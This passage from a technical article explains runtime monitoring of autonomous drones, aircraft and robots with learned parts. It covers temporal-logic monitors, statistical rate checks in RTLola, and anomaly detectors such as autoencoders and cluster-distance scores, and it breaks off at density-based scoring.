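# Learned anomaly detectors and statistical checks in the runtime verification of machine-learning and autonomous systems

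## What a runtime monitor does and where fixed rules run out

In runtime verification, a separate program or circuit, called a monitor, checks a single execution of a system against a formally stated property while the system runs. The name dates from a workshop in 2001, though hardware watchdog timers had done a simple version of the job long before. Engineers use runtime verification where testing and formal verification fall short. Testing covers only the scenarios that the testers chose. Formal verification proves that a mathematical model of the system satisfies the property in every possible run, but Schirmer (2025) notes in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* that such proofs scale badly once the model includes continuous motion and the physical world. A monitor checks the real system during the current run and can do without a model, but it gives no assurance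 about runs that have not happened.

A delivery drone, for example, may have to land on a marked pad. Its camera takes ten images, or frames, a second. A neural network trained on labelled photographs of pads returns the pad's position in each frame or reports that it found none, and a conventional flight controller steers towards that position. The network is a learned component because its behaviour comes from training, whereas the controller's comes from equations that engineers wrote and can analyse. Researchers have built similar systems. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, built a drone system that finds safe landing areas with on-board sensors and monitors its own learned components in flight. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing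 System*, estimate an aircraft's position from images of the runway and reject faulty network outputs as they occur.

### From a formula to a running monitor

The monitor observes a trace, which is a sequence of events or sensor values. For the drone, each step of the trace holds the altitude, the current flight command and the network's output. A property divides traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Engineers build it from predicates, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the altitude is above 5 m" or "the network reports a pad". They join the predicates using temporal logic, which provides "and", "or", "not" and a few operators that refer to time.

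"Always (altitude above 5 m)" holds if the predicate is true at every step. The drone might have to obey this rule while searching for the pad. "Eventually (the network reports a pad)" holds if the predicate is true at one or more steps. "(Not descending) until (the network reports a pad)" holds if a report comes at some step and the drone does not descend at any step before it. The operators can also take time limits, as in "eventually within 30 seconds". Schirmer specifies a route through waypoints A, B and G, in that order, by combining three formulas: not at B until at A, not at G until at B, and eventually at G.

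Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define three verdicts that a monitor can output. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the trace so far satisfies the property, "violated" if every continuation violates it, and "undecided" otherwise. To build a monitor from a formula, Bollig constructs two finite-state machines that read the trace in parallel. One accepts exactly those traces after which the property is certain to hold, and the other accepts those after which it is certain to fail. The verdict depends on which machine, if either, is in an accepting state.

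The monitor for the "until" formula reduces to three states. It starts in a waiting state, where the verdict is "undecided". If the network reports a pad, the monitor moves to "satisfied". If the drone descends without a report, it moves to "violated". Otherwise it keeps waiting. Each step takes one table lookup, and the monitor doesn't need to store the trace. No transition leads out of the two final states, and Bollig proves that verdicts are permanent in general. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*, make permanence part of the definition of a monitor, because nobody can depend on a verdict that later events may revoke.

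Automatic translation also spares engineers some error-prone programming. Schirmer compares two monitors for the rule that three consecutive altimeter readings must rise within a second of a climb command. The rule takes three lines in a dedicated monitoring language, while the handwritten version takes about forty lines of pseudocode and a separate timer thread, which can introduce race conditions.

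A monitor that runs on the drone's own computer has quick access to internal data and shares a clock with everything else. A monitor on separate hardware keeps running if the drone's computer crashes, but it has access to less data and its designers must synchronise the clocks. A monitor can also work offline, on a log file after landing, when time and memory hardly matter. The purpose of monitoring in flight is to act on the verdict, for instance through run-time assurance, an architecture in which the monitor hands control from an unproven function to a trusted recovery function.

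### The margin of a verdict

If the requirement is "altitude always above 5 m", a yes-or-no verdict is the same for a flight at 5.1 m and a flight at 50 m. Many monitors therefore compute a robustness value, a signed margin by which a trace satisfies a formula (positive) or violates it (negative). For the predicate "altitude above 5 m", the margin at step *i* is *h*ᵢ − 5, where *h*ᵢ is the altitude in metres. For "always", the monitor takes the minimum of these margins over the trace.

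| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude (m) | 12.0 | 9.5 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Margin (m) | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Robustness value so far | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

After five steps the robustness value is 0.8, because the drone came within 0.8 m of the limit at step 4. The sixth reading lowers it to −0.4, so the property is violated. The other operators work similarly. "Eventually" takes the maximum over the trace, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. For "*a* until *b*", the calculation takes the smaller of *b*'s margin at each step where *b* might come true and *a*'s lowest margin before that step. The largest of these values is the result. Schirmer counts a value of exactly zero, which lies on the boundary, as satisfaction.

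While the drone is still in the air, the value for "always" can fall but never rise. The violation at step 6 is therefore final, although a later reading of 3 m would lower the value further, to −2. The value of 0.8 after step 5 was provisional, since a later reading could still make it negative. To represent this uncertainty, Deshmukh and colleagues, in earlier work that Schirmer summarises, compute an interval that bounds the robustness value of every possible continuation. After step 5, the upper end of that interval would be 0.8.

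Taking the minimum means that one faulty altimeter reading can determine the value for a whole flight. It also means that a formula combining altitude and battery charge compares metres with percentage points, so the designers have to choose a common scale before the value means much.

### What a finite trace can settle

For some properties, the verdict stays "undecided" however long the monitor runs. A prefix is a finite beginning of an infinite trace. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) defines a prefix as good if every infinite continuation of it satisfies the property, and as bad if none does. A prefix is ugly if no finite extension of it is good or bad. In the classical definition, a property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix, so further observations could always still bring a verdict.

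Any prefix that contains a reading of 5 m or less is bad for "always (altitude above 5 m)", but no prefix is good, since the drone may still sink later. "Eventually (the network reports a pad)" has good prefixes and no bad ones. Both formulas are monitorable. The "until" formula has prefixes of both kinds. If a drone has hovered for an hour without a report and without descending, the prefix is neither good nor bad, but it is not ugly either, because the next step can satisfy or violate the formula. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives the same example in abstract form.

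The property "always eventually *a*", where *a* stands for "the network reports the pad", requires *a* to occur again and again. Any finite trace, even a million frames with the pad reported in each, can still continue in a way that satisfies the property, if a report follows at every later step, or violates it, if no report ever follows. So no prefix is good or bad, and all are ugly.

Engineers usually avoid this problem by adding a time limit. "At least one report in every 50 consecutive frames" has bad prefixes, since 50 empty frames in a row violate it permanently. This property is stricter than the original, but probably closer to what the drone's designers wanted. Most of Schirmer's temporal examples from aviation include such a limit. One requires a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser, to produce a valid measurement every second. Another remedy is to let the monitor give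 provisional verdicts. For "every loss of the pad is followed by a new sighting", it can output "presumably false" while the pad is lost and "presumably true" once the network has found it again.

Researchers disagree on how much to require before calling a property monitorable. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) discusses weak monitorability, under which a property needs only one prefix that is not ugly. The property "*a* holds now, and *a* occurs again and again" is weakly monitorable because a trace that begins without *a* violates it at once. But if *a* holds at the first step, the verdict stays "undecided" forever. Aceto and colleagues find no generally accepted definition in the literature and describe a spectrum in which requiring fewer guarantees from monitors makes more properties monitorable. At the lowest level every property qualifies, because even a monitor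 that never gives a verdict meets the requirement of never giving a wrong one. Weak guarantees can be enough for a best-effort search for bugs, but a monitor that may be unable to reach a verdict after its first observation is of little use for a drone flying above people.

### Three places where a fixed rule fails

So far, every predicate has been a simple comparison on a value in the trace, and every property has been about the order and timing of such predicates. Many requirements for a drone with a camera network do not have this form.

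Some requirements concern a frequency or a distribution. Suppose the network should find the pad in at least 95 per cent of the frames that show it. "Always" is too strict, because one missed frame violates it, and "eventually" is far too lax. If the requirement is read as a long-run rate, it has only ugly prefixes, because later frames can outweigh any finite record. A monitor can instead count successes over a window of 200 frames and require 190. But if the true rate is exactly 95 per cent and the frames are independent, about three windows in ten will show 188 successes or fewer by chance alone. A fixed count therefore cannot determine whether 188 successes indicate a problem, which is a statistical question.

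Sensor readings raise the same difficulty. Schirmer cites an aerospace guideline under which a monitor should tolerate brief, harmless disturbances, such as a sudden jump in the position reported by satellite navigation. A rule that raises an alarm at the first reading beyond a limit cannot tolerate them. Nor can any single reading show that the altimeter's errors have departed from the spread the designers assumed, because that spread is a property of the process that produces the readings.

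Other requirements depend on a condition that no sensor measures. For example, the drone should not go below 5 m unless the pad is clear. This is easy to write as the formula "always (altitude above 5 m, or pad clear)", but neither the altimeter nor the satellite receiver supplies the value of "pad clear". Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, observe that conventional safety monitors work well where engineers can measure the state of the system and its surroundings and can formalise the hazards. A conventional monitor can also supervise a learned component from outside by using a redundant source of information, but they see no straightforward alternative to neural networks for complex vision tasks.

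A partial substitute sometimes exists. Schirmer wrote a specification that cross-checks a learned object detector against a conventional lidar-based one, and tested it in flight. The cross-check reduces the learned detector's false positives. Because lidar measures distance, however, it will detect a crate on the pad but may miss a flat sheet of plastic.

The last and widest gap is that nobody has written down what the network should do. A person can follow the instruction "Return the position of the pad", but it does not define a pad in terms of pixel values. As Dario and colleagues point out, engineers mostly use learned models because they cannot fully specify the task and can only give examples of it. Rules about the network's internal values do not help much either, since a limit on the output of one artificial neuron has no evident connection with the safety of the aircraft. Wu, Falcone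 and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, conclude that verification has to shift from behaviour to data. The designer first records what known examples look like, or what patterns they produce inside the network, and the monitor then compares each new input with that record. Because the reference is now a sample of past cases instead of a requirement, an alarm indicates that the new case differs from them but does not establish whether the network's output is wrong.

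Even without a complete specification, designers often have parts of one. For example, they know that a landing pad does not jump 20 m between two frames. Satellite navigation receivers check that redundant measurements agree with one another, and Valentin and colleagues adapted this integrity check to the points that their network locates on a runway. Such checks can catch gross errors, but they would likely pass a false pad that has the right shape and holds a steady position from frame to frame.

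### Unusual input, wrong output, violation, hazard

A learned monitor is one with at least one part trained on data. It may raise an alarm for any of four things, which the literature does not always distinguish.

Snow has fallen around the landing pad, but the training photographs showed none. The input is therefore out-of-distribution, meaning it comes from a different distribution than the training data. The network still returns the right position, and the drone lands correctly.

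On a clear summer day, over a street like most of those in the training set, the network mistakes the white roof of a parked van for the landing pad. The output is wrong even though the input is familiar. The drone is still at 30 m, and the network corrects the mistake in the next frames, before it has any effect.

A gust pushes the drone down to 4.6 m while it searches for the pad over an empty field. This violates the property "always (altitude above 5 m)", although the network made no error and nobody is near enough to be hurt.

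A child runs onto the pad while the drone is descending. The training set included photographs of people near pads, and the network locates the pad correctly. The drone also satisfies every property its designers wrote, because they left out "the pad is clear" when they had no sensor to check it. The situation is a hazard, meaning that it could lead to harm. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021) describe a comparable hazard in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, where a drone that loses navigation over a city could land on a busy road and cause a fatal accident.

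A model can give correct outputs on unusual inputs, and experiments can measure how often it does. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of small test photographs. An image classifier's accuracy fell from about 94 per cent to 80 per cent at brightness factor 2, and to 38 per cent at factor 4. The images at factor 2 are arguably unusual, yet the classifier still labels most of them correctly. The evaluator must also choose where "unusual" begins. Guérin and colleagues therefore propose that monitors instead target the model's scope, the set of inputs on which this particular network gives the correct answer. The scope changes when engineers retrain the network, whereas the boundary of the training distribution depends only on the data.

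Dario and colleagues add the operational design domain, the conditions under which the designers intend the system to work. Flying a daytime drone at night breaches those conditions whether or not the network still performs well. They also caution that many threatening inputs cause no failure, and that some failures have causes that do not appear in the input.

A wrong output does not always lead to a hazard either. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) gives a monitor for drone emergency landing two scores. One measures how well it detects wrong landing candidates, and the other compares the zone the drone finally selects with and without the monitor. The scores can differ because missing a bad candidate does no harm if the drone would have landed elsewhere anyway, while a false alarm at the best zone may send it to a worse one.

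### False alarms and missed detections

Two rates describe how often a monitor errs. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that trigger an alarm. The missed-detection rate is the share of cases that should trigger an alarm but don't. Guérin and colleagues link false alarms to lost availability, because the system discards good outputs, and missed detections to lost safety.

Both rates depend on what the monitor is supposed to detect. An alarm at the snowy pad is correct if the monitor is supposed to detect unusual input, but false if it is supposed to detect wrong output. The same monitor can therefore score well in one study and poorly in another.

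False-alarm and missed-detection rates also depend on whether a case is a single frame or a whole run. A one-minute landing at ten frames a second has 600 frames. If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent per frame and frames are independent, the chance that a faultless landing sets off no alarm is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2 per cent. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so false alarms cluster and more landings would pass without one, but a rate that looks small per frame can still be unusable per run. Missed detections look less frequent when counted per run. If the network mistakes a van for the pad during 20 frames and the monitor raises an alarm at one of them, it has missed 95 per cent of those frames, but the run counts as a detection.

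A learned monitor typically outputs a score that rises as the input gets stranger, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also causes more false alarms. Designers have to set it before the flight, using held-out data. Some use conformal prediction, a method that guarantees an error rate if the held-out and new data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, that the correct answers are often unavailable once a system is in operation. A drone in flight, for example, has no record of the landing pad's true position to check its estimate against. Engineers therefore calculate error rates from labelled recordings, and those rates hold for new flights only as far as the flights resemble the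 recordings.

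## Statistical properties in a monitoring language

Some requirements that a fixed rule cannot express can still be monitored without training a model. An engineer can write an average, a count or a rate as a function, and several monitoring languages, including RTLola, allow that function directly in the property. An RTLola specification consists of streams, which are sequences of values over time. An input stream carries readings from a sensor, and an output stream holds values that the monitor calculates from other streams. A trigger is a condition with a message that the monitor sends when the condition becomes true.

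### From altimeter readings to a trigger

One of Schirmer's examples requires that the average altitude over one second change by at most 5 m from one second to the next. In plain temporal logic this becomes "always *p*", where *p* stands for the whole calculation. Somebody then has to program *p* outside the formula, and the 5 m limit appears only in that code.

Schirmer writes the check in three lines of RTLola. The first declares `altitude` as an input stream of numbers. The second defines an output stream, `avg_alt`, which the monitor updates once a second with the mean of the readings from the last second, or with 0.0 if there were none. The third is a trigger that sends a warning if the current value of `avg_alt` differs from the previous one by more than 5.0. In the first second there is no previous value, so the monitor compares the average with itself.

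| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average altitude (m) | 30.0 | 29.2 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 0.0 (no readings) | 22.1 |
| Change (m) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
| Warning | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

The trigger cannot distinguish a jump in the altimeter reading from a real drop in the drone's height, so the warning in second 3 could mean either. The default value caused the warnings in seconds 5 and 6. The altimeter sent no reading for a second, and the monitor used the default value instead, which registered as a fall to the ground followed by a jump back up. An engineer who wants a different message for a missing reading has to write a second trigger.

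Averaging makes the monitor less sensitive to single faulty readings. With ten readings a second at a true altitude of 12 m, one false reading has to be more than 50 m off to move the average by more than 5 m. But averaging also delays the monitor's reaction by up to a second and hides smaller errors. Schirmer also gives a specification that counts consecutive readings above 200 m, so that a trigger can wait until the count exceeds ten. Another specification warns when the average number of satellites in range falls below seven.

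### Why a mean fits in fixed memory and a median does not

An on-board monitor has to run for the whole flight in a fixed amount of memory. For the altitude rule, it needs to store only three numbers: the sum of the readings in the current second, their count, and the previous average. When a reading arrives, the monitor adds it to the sum, raises the count by one and discards the reading, so the memory it needs does not depend on how many readings the altimeter delivers per second.

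RTLola restricts its real-time windows to list homomorphisms, which are functions whose result for a list can be computed from the results for its parts alone, wherever the list is split. Sums, counts and maxima have this property. The mean does not, because combining two partial means also requires the number of readings in each part. The monitor instead computes the sum and count, which as a pair do have the property, and divides the sum by the count at the end. If it also computes the sum of squares, it can calculate the variance.

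Splitting the list matters for sliding windows. For a two-second average updated every second, the monitor keeps one pair for each of the last two seconds and drops the older pair when a new second begins. For a maximum, it likewise keeps one maximum for each second, because a single running maximum would leave no record of the second-highest reading once the highest leaves the window.

The exact median of a set of readings cannot be computed from the medians of its parts. The readings 1, 2, 9 and 3, 4, 5 have the medians 2 and 4, and all six together have the median 3.5. The readings 2, 2, 2 and 4, 4, 4 have the same two medians, but their joint median is 3. Any reading so far might turn out to be the middle one later. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, conclude that a median over a real-time window requires the monitor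 to store every value, which no fixed memory can guarantee when the number of arrivals has no limit. If the altimeter never exceeds ten readings a second, ten memory cells are enough for a one-second window, but that bound comes from the sensor, not the specification. A monitor can also approximate the median by counting readings in bins 10 cm wide.

The restriction to list homomorphisms lets a compiler calculate a monitor's memory needs before flight. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) analysed specifications for consistency and resource usage and translated them automatically into circuits for an FPGA (a reconfigurable chip) on unmanned aircraft of the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Their method also guarantees that the monitor does not interfere with the aircraft's normal operation. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) names a fully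 electric Volocopter aircraft as a second major application.

### How many frames it takes to estimate a rate

A monitor with bounded memory must still determine what the rate in a finite window indicates. Suppose the drone's camera link may lose at most 2 per cent of its frames, and the monitor has counted 30 dropouts in 1,000 frames. The observed rate of 3 per cent is exact for those frames, but the requirement concerns the probability of a dropout, which the monitor can only estimate.

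Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an estimate is likely to be off. Let *p* be the true rate, *p̂* the observed rate and *n* the number of independent frames. Then, for any margin *ε*,

P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nε*²).

For 95 per cent confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.05, which gives *ε* = √(ln 40 / 2*n*).

| Independent frames | Margin (percentage points) | Time at 30 frames a second | Time at 10 frames a second |
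|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±9.6 | 7 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 | 33 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 4,600 | ±2.0 | 2.6 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 18,400 | ±1.0 | 10 minutes | 31 minutes |

With 1,000 frames, an observed rate of 3 per cent is compatible with any true rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent, so by this bound the monitor cannot determine whether the true rate exceeds the 2 per cent limit. A conservative monitor would output "violated" only if the observed rate exceeded 6.3 per cent. It could not output "satisfied" even if every frame arrived, because the margin of 4.3 percentage points is larger than the limit. Halving the margin requires four times as many frames.

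Hoeffding's inequality is conservative here because it must cover every possible rate, including 50 per cent, where chance fluctuations are largest. If all frames have the same dropout probability, the engineer can use the binomial distribution instead. For 30 dropouts in 1,000 frames, it gives an interval from just over 2.0 to about 4.3 per cent, so the 2 per cent limit lies just below the interval. The two methods differ most when no frames are missing: the binomial calculation rules out a rate above 2 per cent after 183 frames, whereas Hoeffding's inequality needs about 4,600. However, Hoeffding's inequality still holds if the dropout probability varies from frame to frame, and then applies to the average probability.

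Both calculations assume that frames are independent, which is rarely true of video. If glare or radio interference makes each block of 30 consecutive frames succeed or fail together, 1,000 frames contain only about 33 independent observations. The margin grows from ±4.3 to about ±23 percentage points, and at 30 frames a second, reaching a margin of ±1 point takes about five hours instead of ten minutes. Using only one frame per second makes the calculation valid again but adds no information. The engineers also have to estimate from recorded flights how long such disturbances last, and an unfamiliar disturbance may last longer.

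A long window also hides short faults. Suppose the dropout rate is normally 1 per cent and rises to 20 per cent for 20 seconds. Over ten minutes, the fault raises the overall rate to only about 1.6 per cent, which still satisfies the requirement. Designers may therefore want a short window for severe faults alongside a long one for gradual deterioration. The 95 per cent also applies to only one calculation at a sample size fixed in advance, so a monitor that recalculates after every frame needs a test that stays valid when repeated.

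The same arithmetic applies to fairness, which Schirmer lists among the uses of runtime verification. A monitor might compare the rates at which a lending system approves applicants from two groups. With 1,000 independent decisions in each group, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about ±6.1 percentage points for the difference between the rates. The margin is wider when one group is small. If the same 2,000 decisions are split 1,900 to 100, it is about ±13.9 points.

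### Statistics on program events

Early statistical work in runtime verification covered ordinary software as well as aircraft. *Statistics and Runtime Verification* (Gauci, Pace and Colombo, 2009) presents LarvaStat, an extension of LARVA, a tool that monitors program events using automata. In LarvaStat, a point statistic consists of a current value, the event that changes it and a rule for the update. For example, a count of failed logins rises by one at each failure. An interval statistic is limited to the period between two events, a fixed time after an event, or a moving window such as the last hour. Each update produces a new event that can trigger properties and other statistics. A property can therefore blacklist a user when the failed-login count passes three, and one statistic can take the maximum of another's averages.

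Gauci and colleagues favour statistics that the monitor can update using only their current value and the new observation. Unlike RTLola, LarvaStat also lets engineers add variables for statistics that need more information, and makes them responsible for limiting memory use. It updates moving windows periodically, so their values can be up to one period out of date.

The case study is an intrusion detector for a file-transfer server. It assigns a risk factor to each user action and multiplies the factors along the sequence of actions, so a series of moderately suspicious steps can trigger an alarm. It also records the mean and variance of each user's behaviour, and treats a sudden heavy load from a previously predictable user as a sign of intrusion. Because watching every session would add too much overhead, the monitor selects sessions at random, with a higher probability when the user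 is risky or the server is less busy. The detector uses twenty statistics and required no change to the server's code. The paper shows that engineers can write and attach such a monitor, but it reports no detection or false-alarm rates that would show whether the monitor catches intruders.

A check based on the mean and variance of a user's behaviour is similar to a learned component, because the data determine what counts as normal for each user. An engineer still chose which quantities to record.

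### Limits from a statistical model

Researchers at NASA and Boeing used a statistical model to set the limits for a conventional monitor. The monitor, R2U2, combines temporal formulas with a Bayesian network, a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Schirmer and colleagues describe its first use on an electric NASA test aircraft, where one formula required the aircraft to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command. The Bayesian network uses the results of such formulas to calculate the probability of various faults.

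He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, paired R2U2 with SYSAI, a tool that builds statistical models of a system from test runs. Their system steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway's centreline in a flight simulator. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it, and a simple controller steers accordingly.

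SYSAI starts a simulated run from a chosen position and heading and records the greatest distance from the centreline. It uses the result to refine a model that predicts this distance for other starting conditions. It then chooses the next starting conditions to improve the model most, mainly near the boundary between safe and unsafe starts. When the distance limit was 30 feet, almost no runs succeeded, while about half did at 40 feet and all did at 50 feet. Runs that started to the left of the centreline did much better than those that started to the right.

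The engineers then turn the model's results into formulas for R2U2. He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, approximate the region of safe starting conditions by a simple shape such as an ellipse, and the monitor checks whether the aircraft starts inside it. They also found that performance fell after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's own shadow appeared in the images. The network's training images were all taken at 9 a.m. The corresponding rule restricts operation to between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m., which includes half an hour after the reported decline.

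Dirt on the camera lens is a harder case because its effect depends on its position. SYSAI identified sensitive regions near the horizon and close to the front wheel, while dirt elsewhere did little harm. In flight, a conventional algorithm locates the obstruction, the monitor weights it by the sensitivity of that region, and a temporal formula checks that it persists. According to He and colleagues, this avoids the many false alarms of a monitor that reacts to every spot of a certain size.

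Some of their formulas count events directly, such as one that allows at most three brief excursions of the network's output within 20 seconds. They regard this as a discrete way of specifying an error rate. That window is far too short to estimate the network's long-run error rate, but no such estimate is needed if several excursions in quick succession are themselves the problem.

At run time, every check is a formula that an engineer can read, even though its limits come from a learned model. The 2022 study did not yet use R2U2's Bayesian network, and the requirements in the 2024 study are all logical or temporal formulas. Neither study measures how often the monitor misses a failure or raises a false alarm, and the limits are only as good as the simulator. Several rules also test the monitored network's own estimate of the aircraft's position. If the network places the aircraft on the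 centreline while the aircraft is drifting towards the edge, the estimated distance stays within its limit and the check passes. He and Schumann add measurements from a navigation system, but they do not treat those as verified either.

### Checking a learned component against a second sensor

The cross-check that Schirmer tested in flight addresses this weakness by comparing the learned component with a separate sensor. A six-rotor drone flew a programmed route over mannequins placed around a landing site. A neural network drew rectangular boxes around people in the camera image about three times a second. A conventional algorithm searched the lidar's depth image about twenty times a second for blobs (compact regions that stand out from their surroundings) and returned the centre and radius of each.

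The RTLola specification accepts a box if a recent blob lies entirely inside it. The monitor first converts the blob's position into camera coordinates, using a formula that is valid only within a certain range of altitudes. It then creates a copy of a stream for each blob and makes four comparisons, one for each side of the box. For example, if a box extends from 400 to 480 pixels horizontally and from 200 to 360 vertically, a blob centred at (440, 280) with a radius of 30 fits inside. With a radius of 45, the blob would extend to 395 on the left, and the monitor would reject the match. Each copy expires after 200 milliseconds, so the monitor stores the blobs from only about four depth images at a time.

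The monitor contains no learned part. It relies on the engineers' knowledge that a real person should also appear as a solid object in the lidar data, so nobody had to define what a person looks like. Schirmer shows one scene in which the monitor confirmed two correct boxes and another in which it rejected a false one, but reports no error rates for the check. The flight therefore shows that the method works on a real aircraft, but not how many false boxes it removes.

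The check can only remove detections, so if the network misses a person, the monitor has no box to compare and reports nothing. If the lidar algorithm misses a person or merges them with a nearby object into one large blob, the monitor may reject a correct box, which is the more dangerous mistake when the drone is about to land. If the network mistakes a crate for a person, the crate will probably appear in the depth image too, and the monitor will accept the false detection.

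## Detectors that learn what normal inputs look like

The lidar cross-check works because engineers know how a person should appear to both sensors. Often nobody can state such a relation, but there are plenty of recordings of normal operation. Engineers can fit an anomaly detector to these recordings alone and use it to give each new observation an anomaly score. Once they set a threshold, a monitor can use "the score is below the threshold" like any other predicate.

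Designers usually leave failures out of the training data because failures are rare, dangerous to provoke and too varied to collect. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows six ways a single robot failed to put a square on a peg. The robot dropped the square early or late, set it down at various angles, or never picked it up.

### Reconstruction error

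An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input through a bottleneck. The encoder *f* compresses an image *x* into a short list of numbers, the code *z* = *f*(*x*), and the decoder *g* turns the code back into an image *x′* = *g*(*z*). Training adjusts both parts until *x′* resembles *x* on normal images. Because the code is much shorter than the image, the network has to exploit regularities in the training images. The usual score is the mean squared difference over all *N* pixel values:

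*s*(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)².

Suppose the drone's camera had only four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. In every training image, the two left pixels show the landing pad and the two right pixels show the ground. The code can then be just two numbers, the average of the left pair and the average of the right pair. The decoder writes each average into both pixels of its pair.

| Image | Pixels | Reconstruction | Score |
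|---|---|---|---|
| Pad and ground, slight noise | 0.82, 0.78, 0.21, 0.19 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.00025 |
| Dark crate on the pad | 0.10, 0.80, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.061 |
| Shadow on the ground beside the pad | 0.80, 0.80, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.020 |
| Lens covered | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

For the crate, each of the two left pixels is off by 0.35. The squared errors add up to 0.245, and dividing by four gives 0.061. With a threshold of 0.01, the detector correctly raises an alarm at the crate, but it also raises one at the harmless shadow. It accepts the image from the covered lens, which it scores as the most normal of all.

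The covered lens passes because the autoencoder has learned that neighbouring pixels are equal, which is also true of a black image. Training rewards good copies of normal images but never penalises good copies of anything else, so the network may also copy images it should reject. The shadow fails because the score counts every deviation from the learned pattern, whether or not it matters for landing. In a real image, averaging can also hide a small object. If a child covers 200 of 100,000 pixels and each is off by 0.5, the score rises by only 0.0005.

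A variational autoencoder encodes each image as a probability distribution *q*(*z*|*x*) over codes instead of a single code. Training minimises

*L*(*x*) = E[−log *p*(*x*|*z*)] + KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term measures how poorly the decoder reconstructs the image, averaged over codes drawn from *q*. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian. Designers can use either *L* or the pixel error alone as the anomaly score. These networks tend to produce blurred copies, so a familiar gravel surface can score higher than an unfamiliar smooth one.

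### Distance to a learned centre

Deep support vector data description does without the copy. A network *φ* maps each input to a point, and training pulls the points of all normal inputs towards a fixed centre *c* by minimising the average of ‖*φ*(*x*ᵢ) − *c*‖², plus a penalty on large weights. The score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre:

*s*(*x*) = ‖*φ*(*x*) − *c*‖².

If the centre is (1, 2), an input that lands at (1.1, 1.8) scores 0.05, and one that lands at (3, 1) scores 5.

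A network trained to map normal inputs close to a centre *c* typically fails by collapsing, which means that it outputs *c* for every input. This reduces the training distance to zero, but it also gives every anomaly a score of zero. Designers make this solution harder to reach by removing the constant terms from the network's layers and choosing the centre before training. Training still favours discarding differences between inputs, which may include the difference that would have revealed an anomaly.

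### Distance to the nearest cluster

A robot's normal work usually has distinct phases, such as reaching, gripping and lifting, so several centres may describe it better than one. PCA-kmeans, which Xu and colleagues adapted from earlier work on robots, places these centres in an embedding, the list of numbers by which a network represents its input. Principal component analysis (PCA) first finds the directions in which the embeddings of successful runs vary most, and a projection *P* keeps only those. The k-means algorithm then groups the projected points around 64 centres *c*ⱼ. The score of a new embedding *e* is its distance from the nearest centre:

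*s*(*e*) = minⱼ ‖*Pe* − *c*ⱼ‖.

PCA discards directions in which normal data hardly vary, although a change in such a direction may be the clearest sign of trouble. If normal embeddings vary mostly along one axis, projecting onto that axis makes an anomaly that differs only along another look normal. Detectors that measure distance from cluster centres can raise false alarms, because a successful run that passes between two centres can receive a high anomaly score.

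Plain distance also ignores how widely each cluster spreads. In *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, Katz, Hutchison and colleagues divide a point's distance from each cluster's centre by the average distance of that cluster's members from the centre, then take the smallest ratio. A point three units from a centre has a ratio of 3 if the members lie one unit away on average, but 0.5 if they lie six units away. Their threshold of 1 is strict because any point farther out than the average member counts as anomalous.

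They used the score to judge finished test runs in simulation from records of how a program ran, such as counts of machine instructions and memory accesses. With their best recording tool, the detector found every violation of a set of handwritten safety rules on a small research robot, with no false alarms. On a commercial warehouse robot, it found half the violations, and a quarter of its alarms were false. The records contain no data values, so a joint that moves too fast may leave no trace in them.

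### Density and logpZO

A density model estimates how probable an observation is under the normal data. Xu and colleagues fit one to image embeddings combined with the robot's state, such as its joint positions. Their score, logpZO, uses flow matching, which trains a network to turn data into random noise or noise into data.

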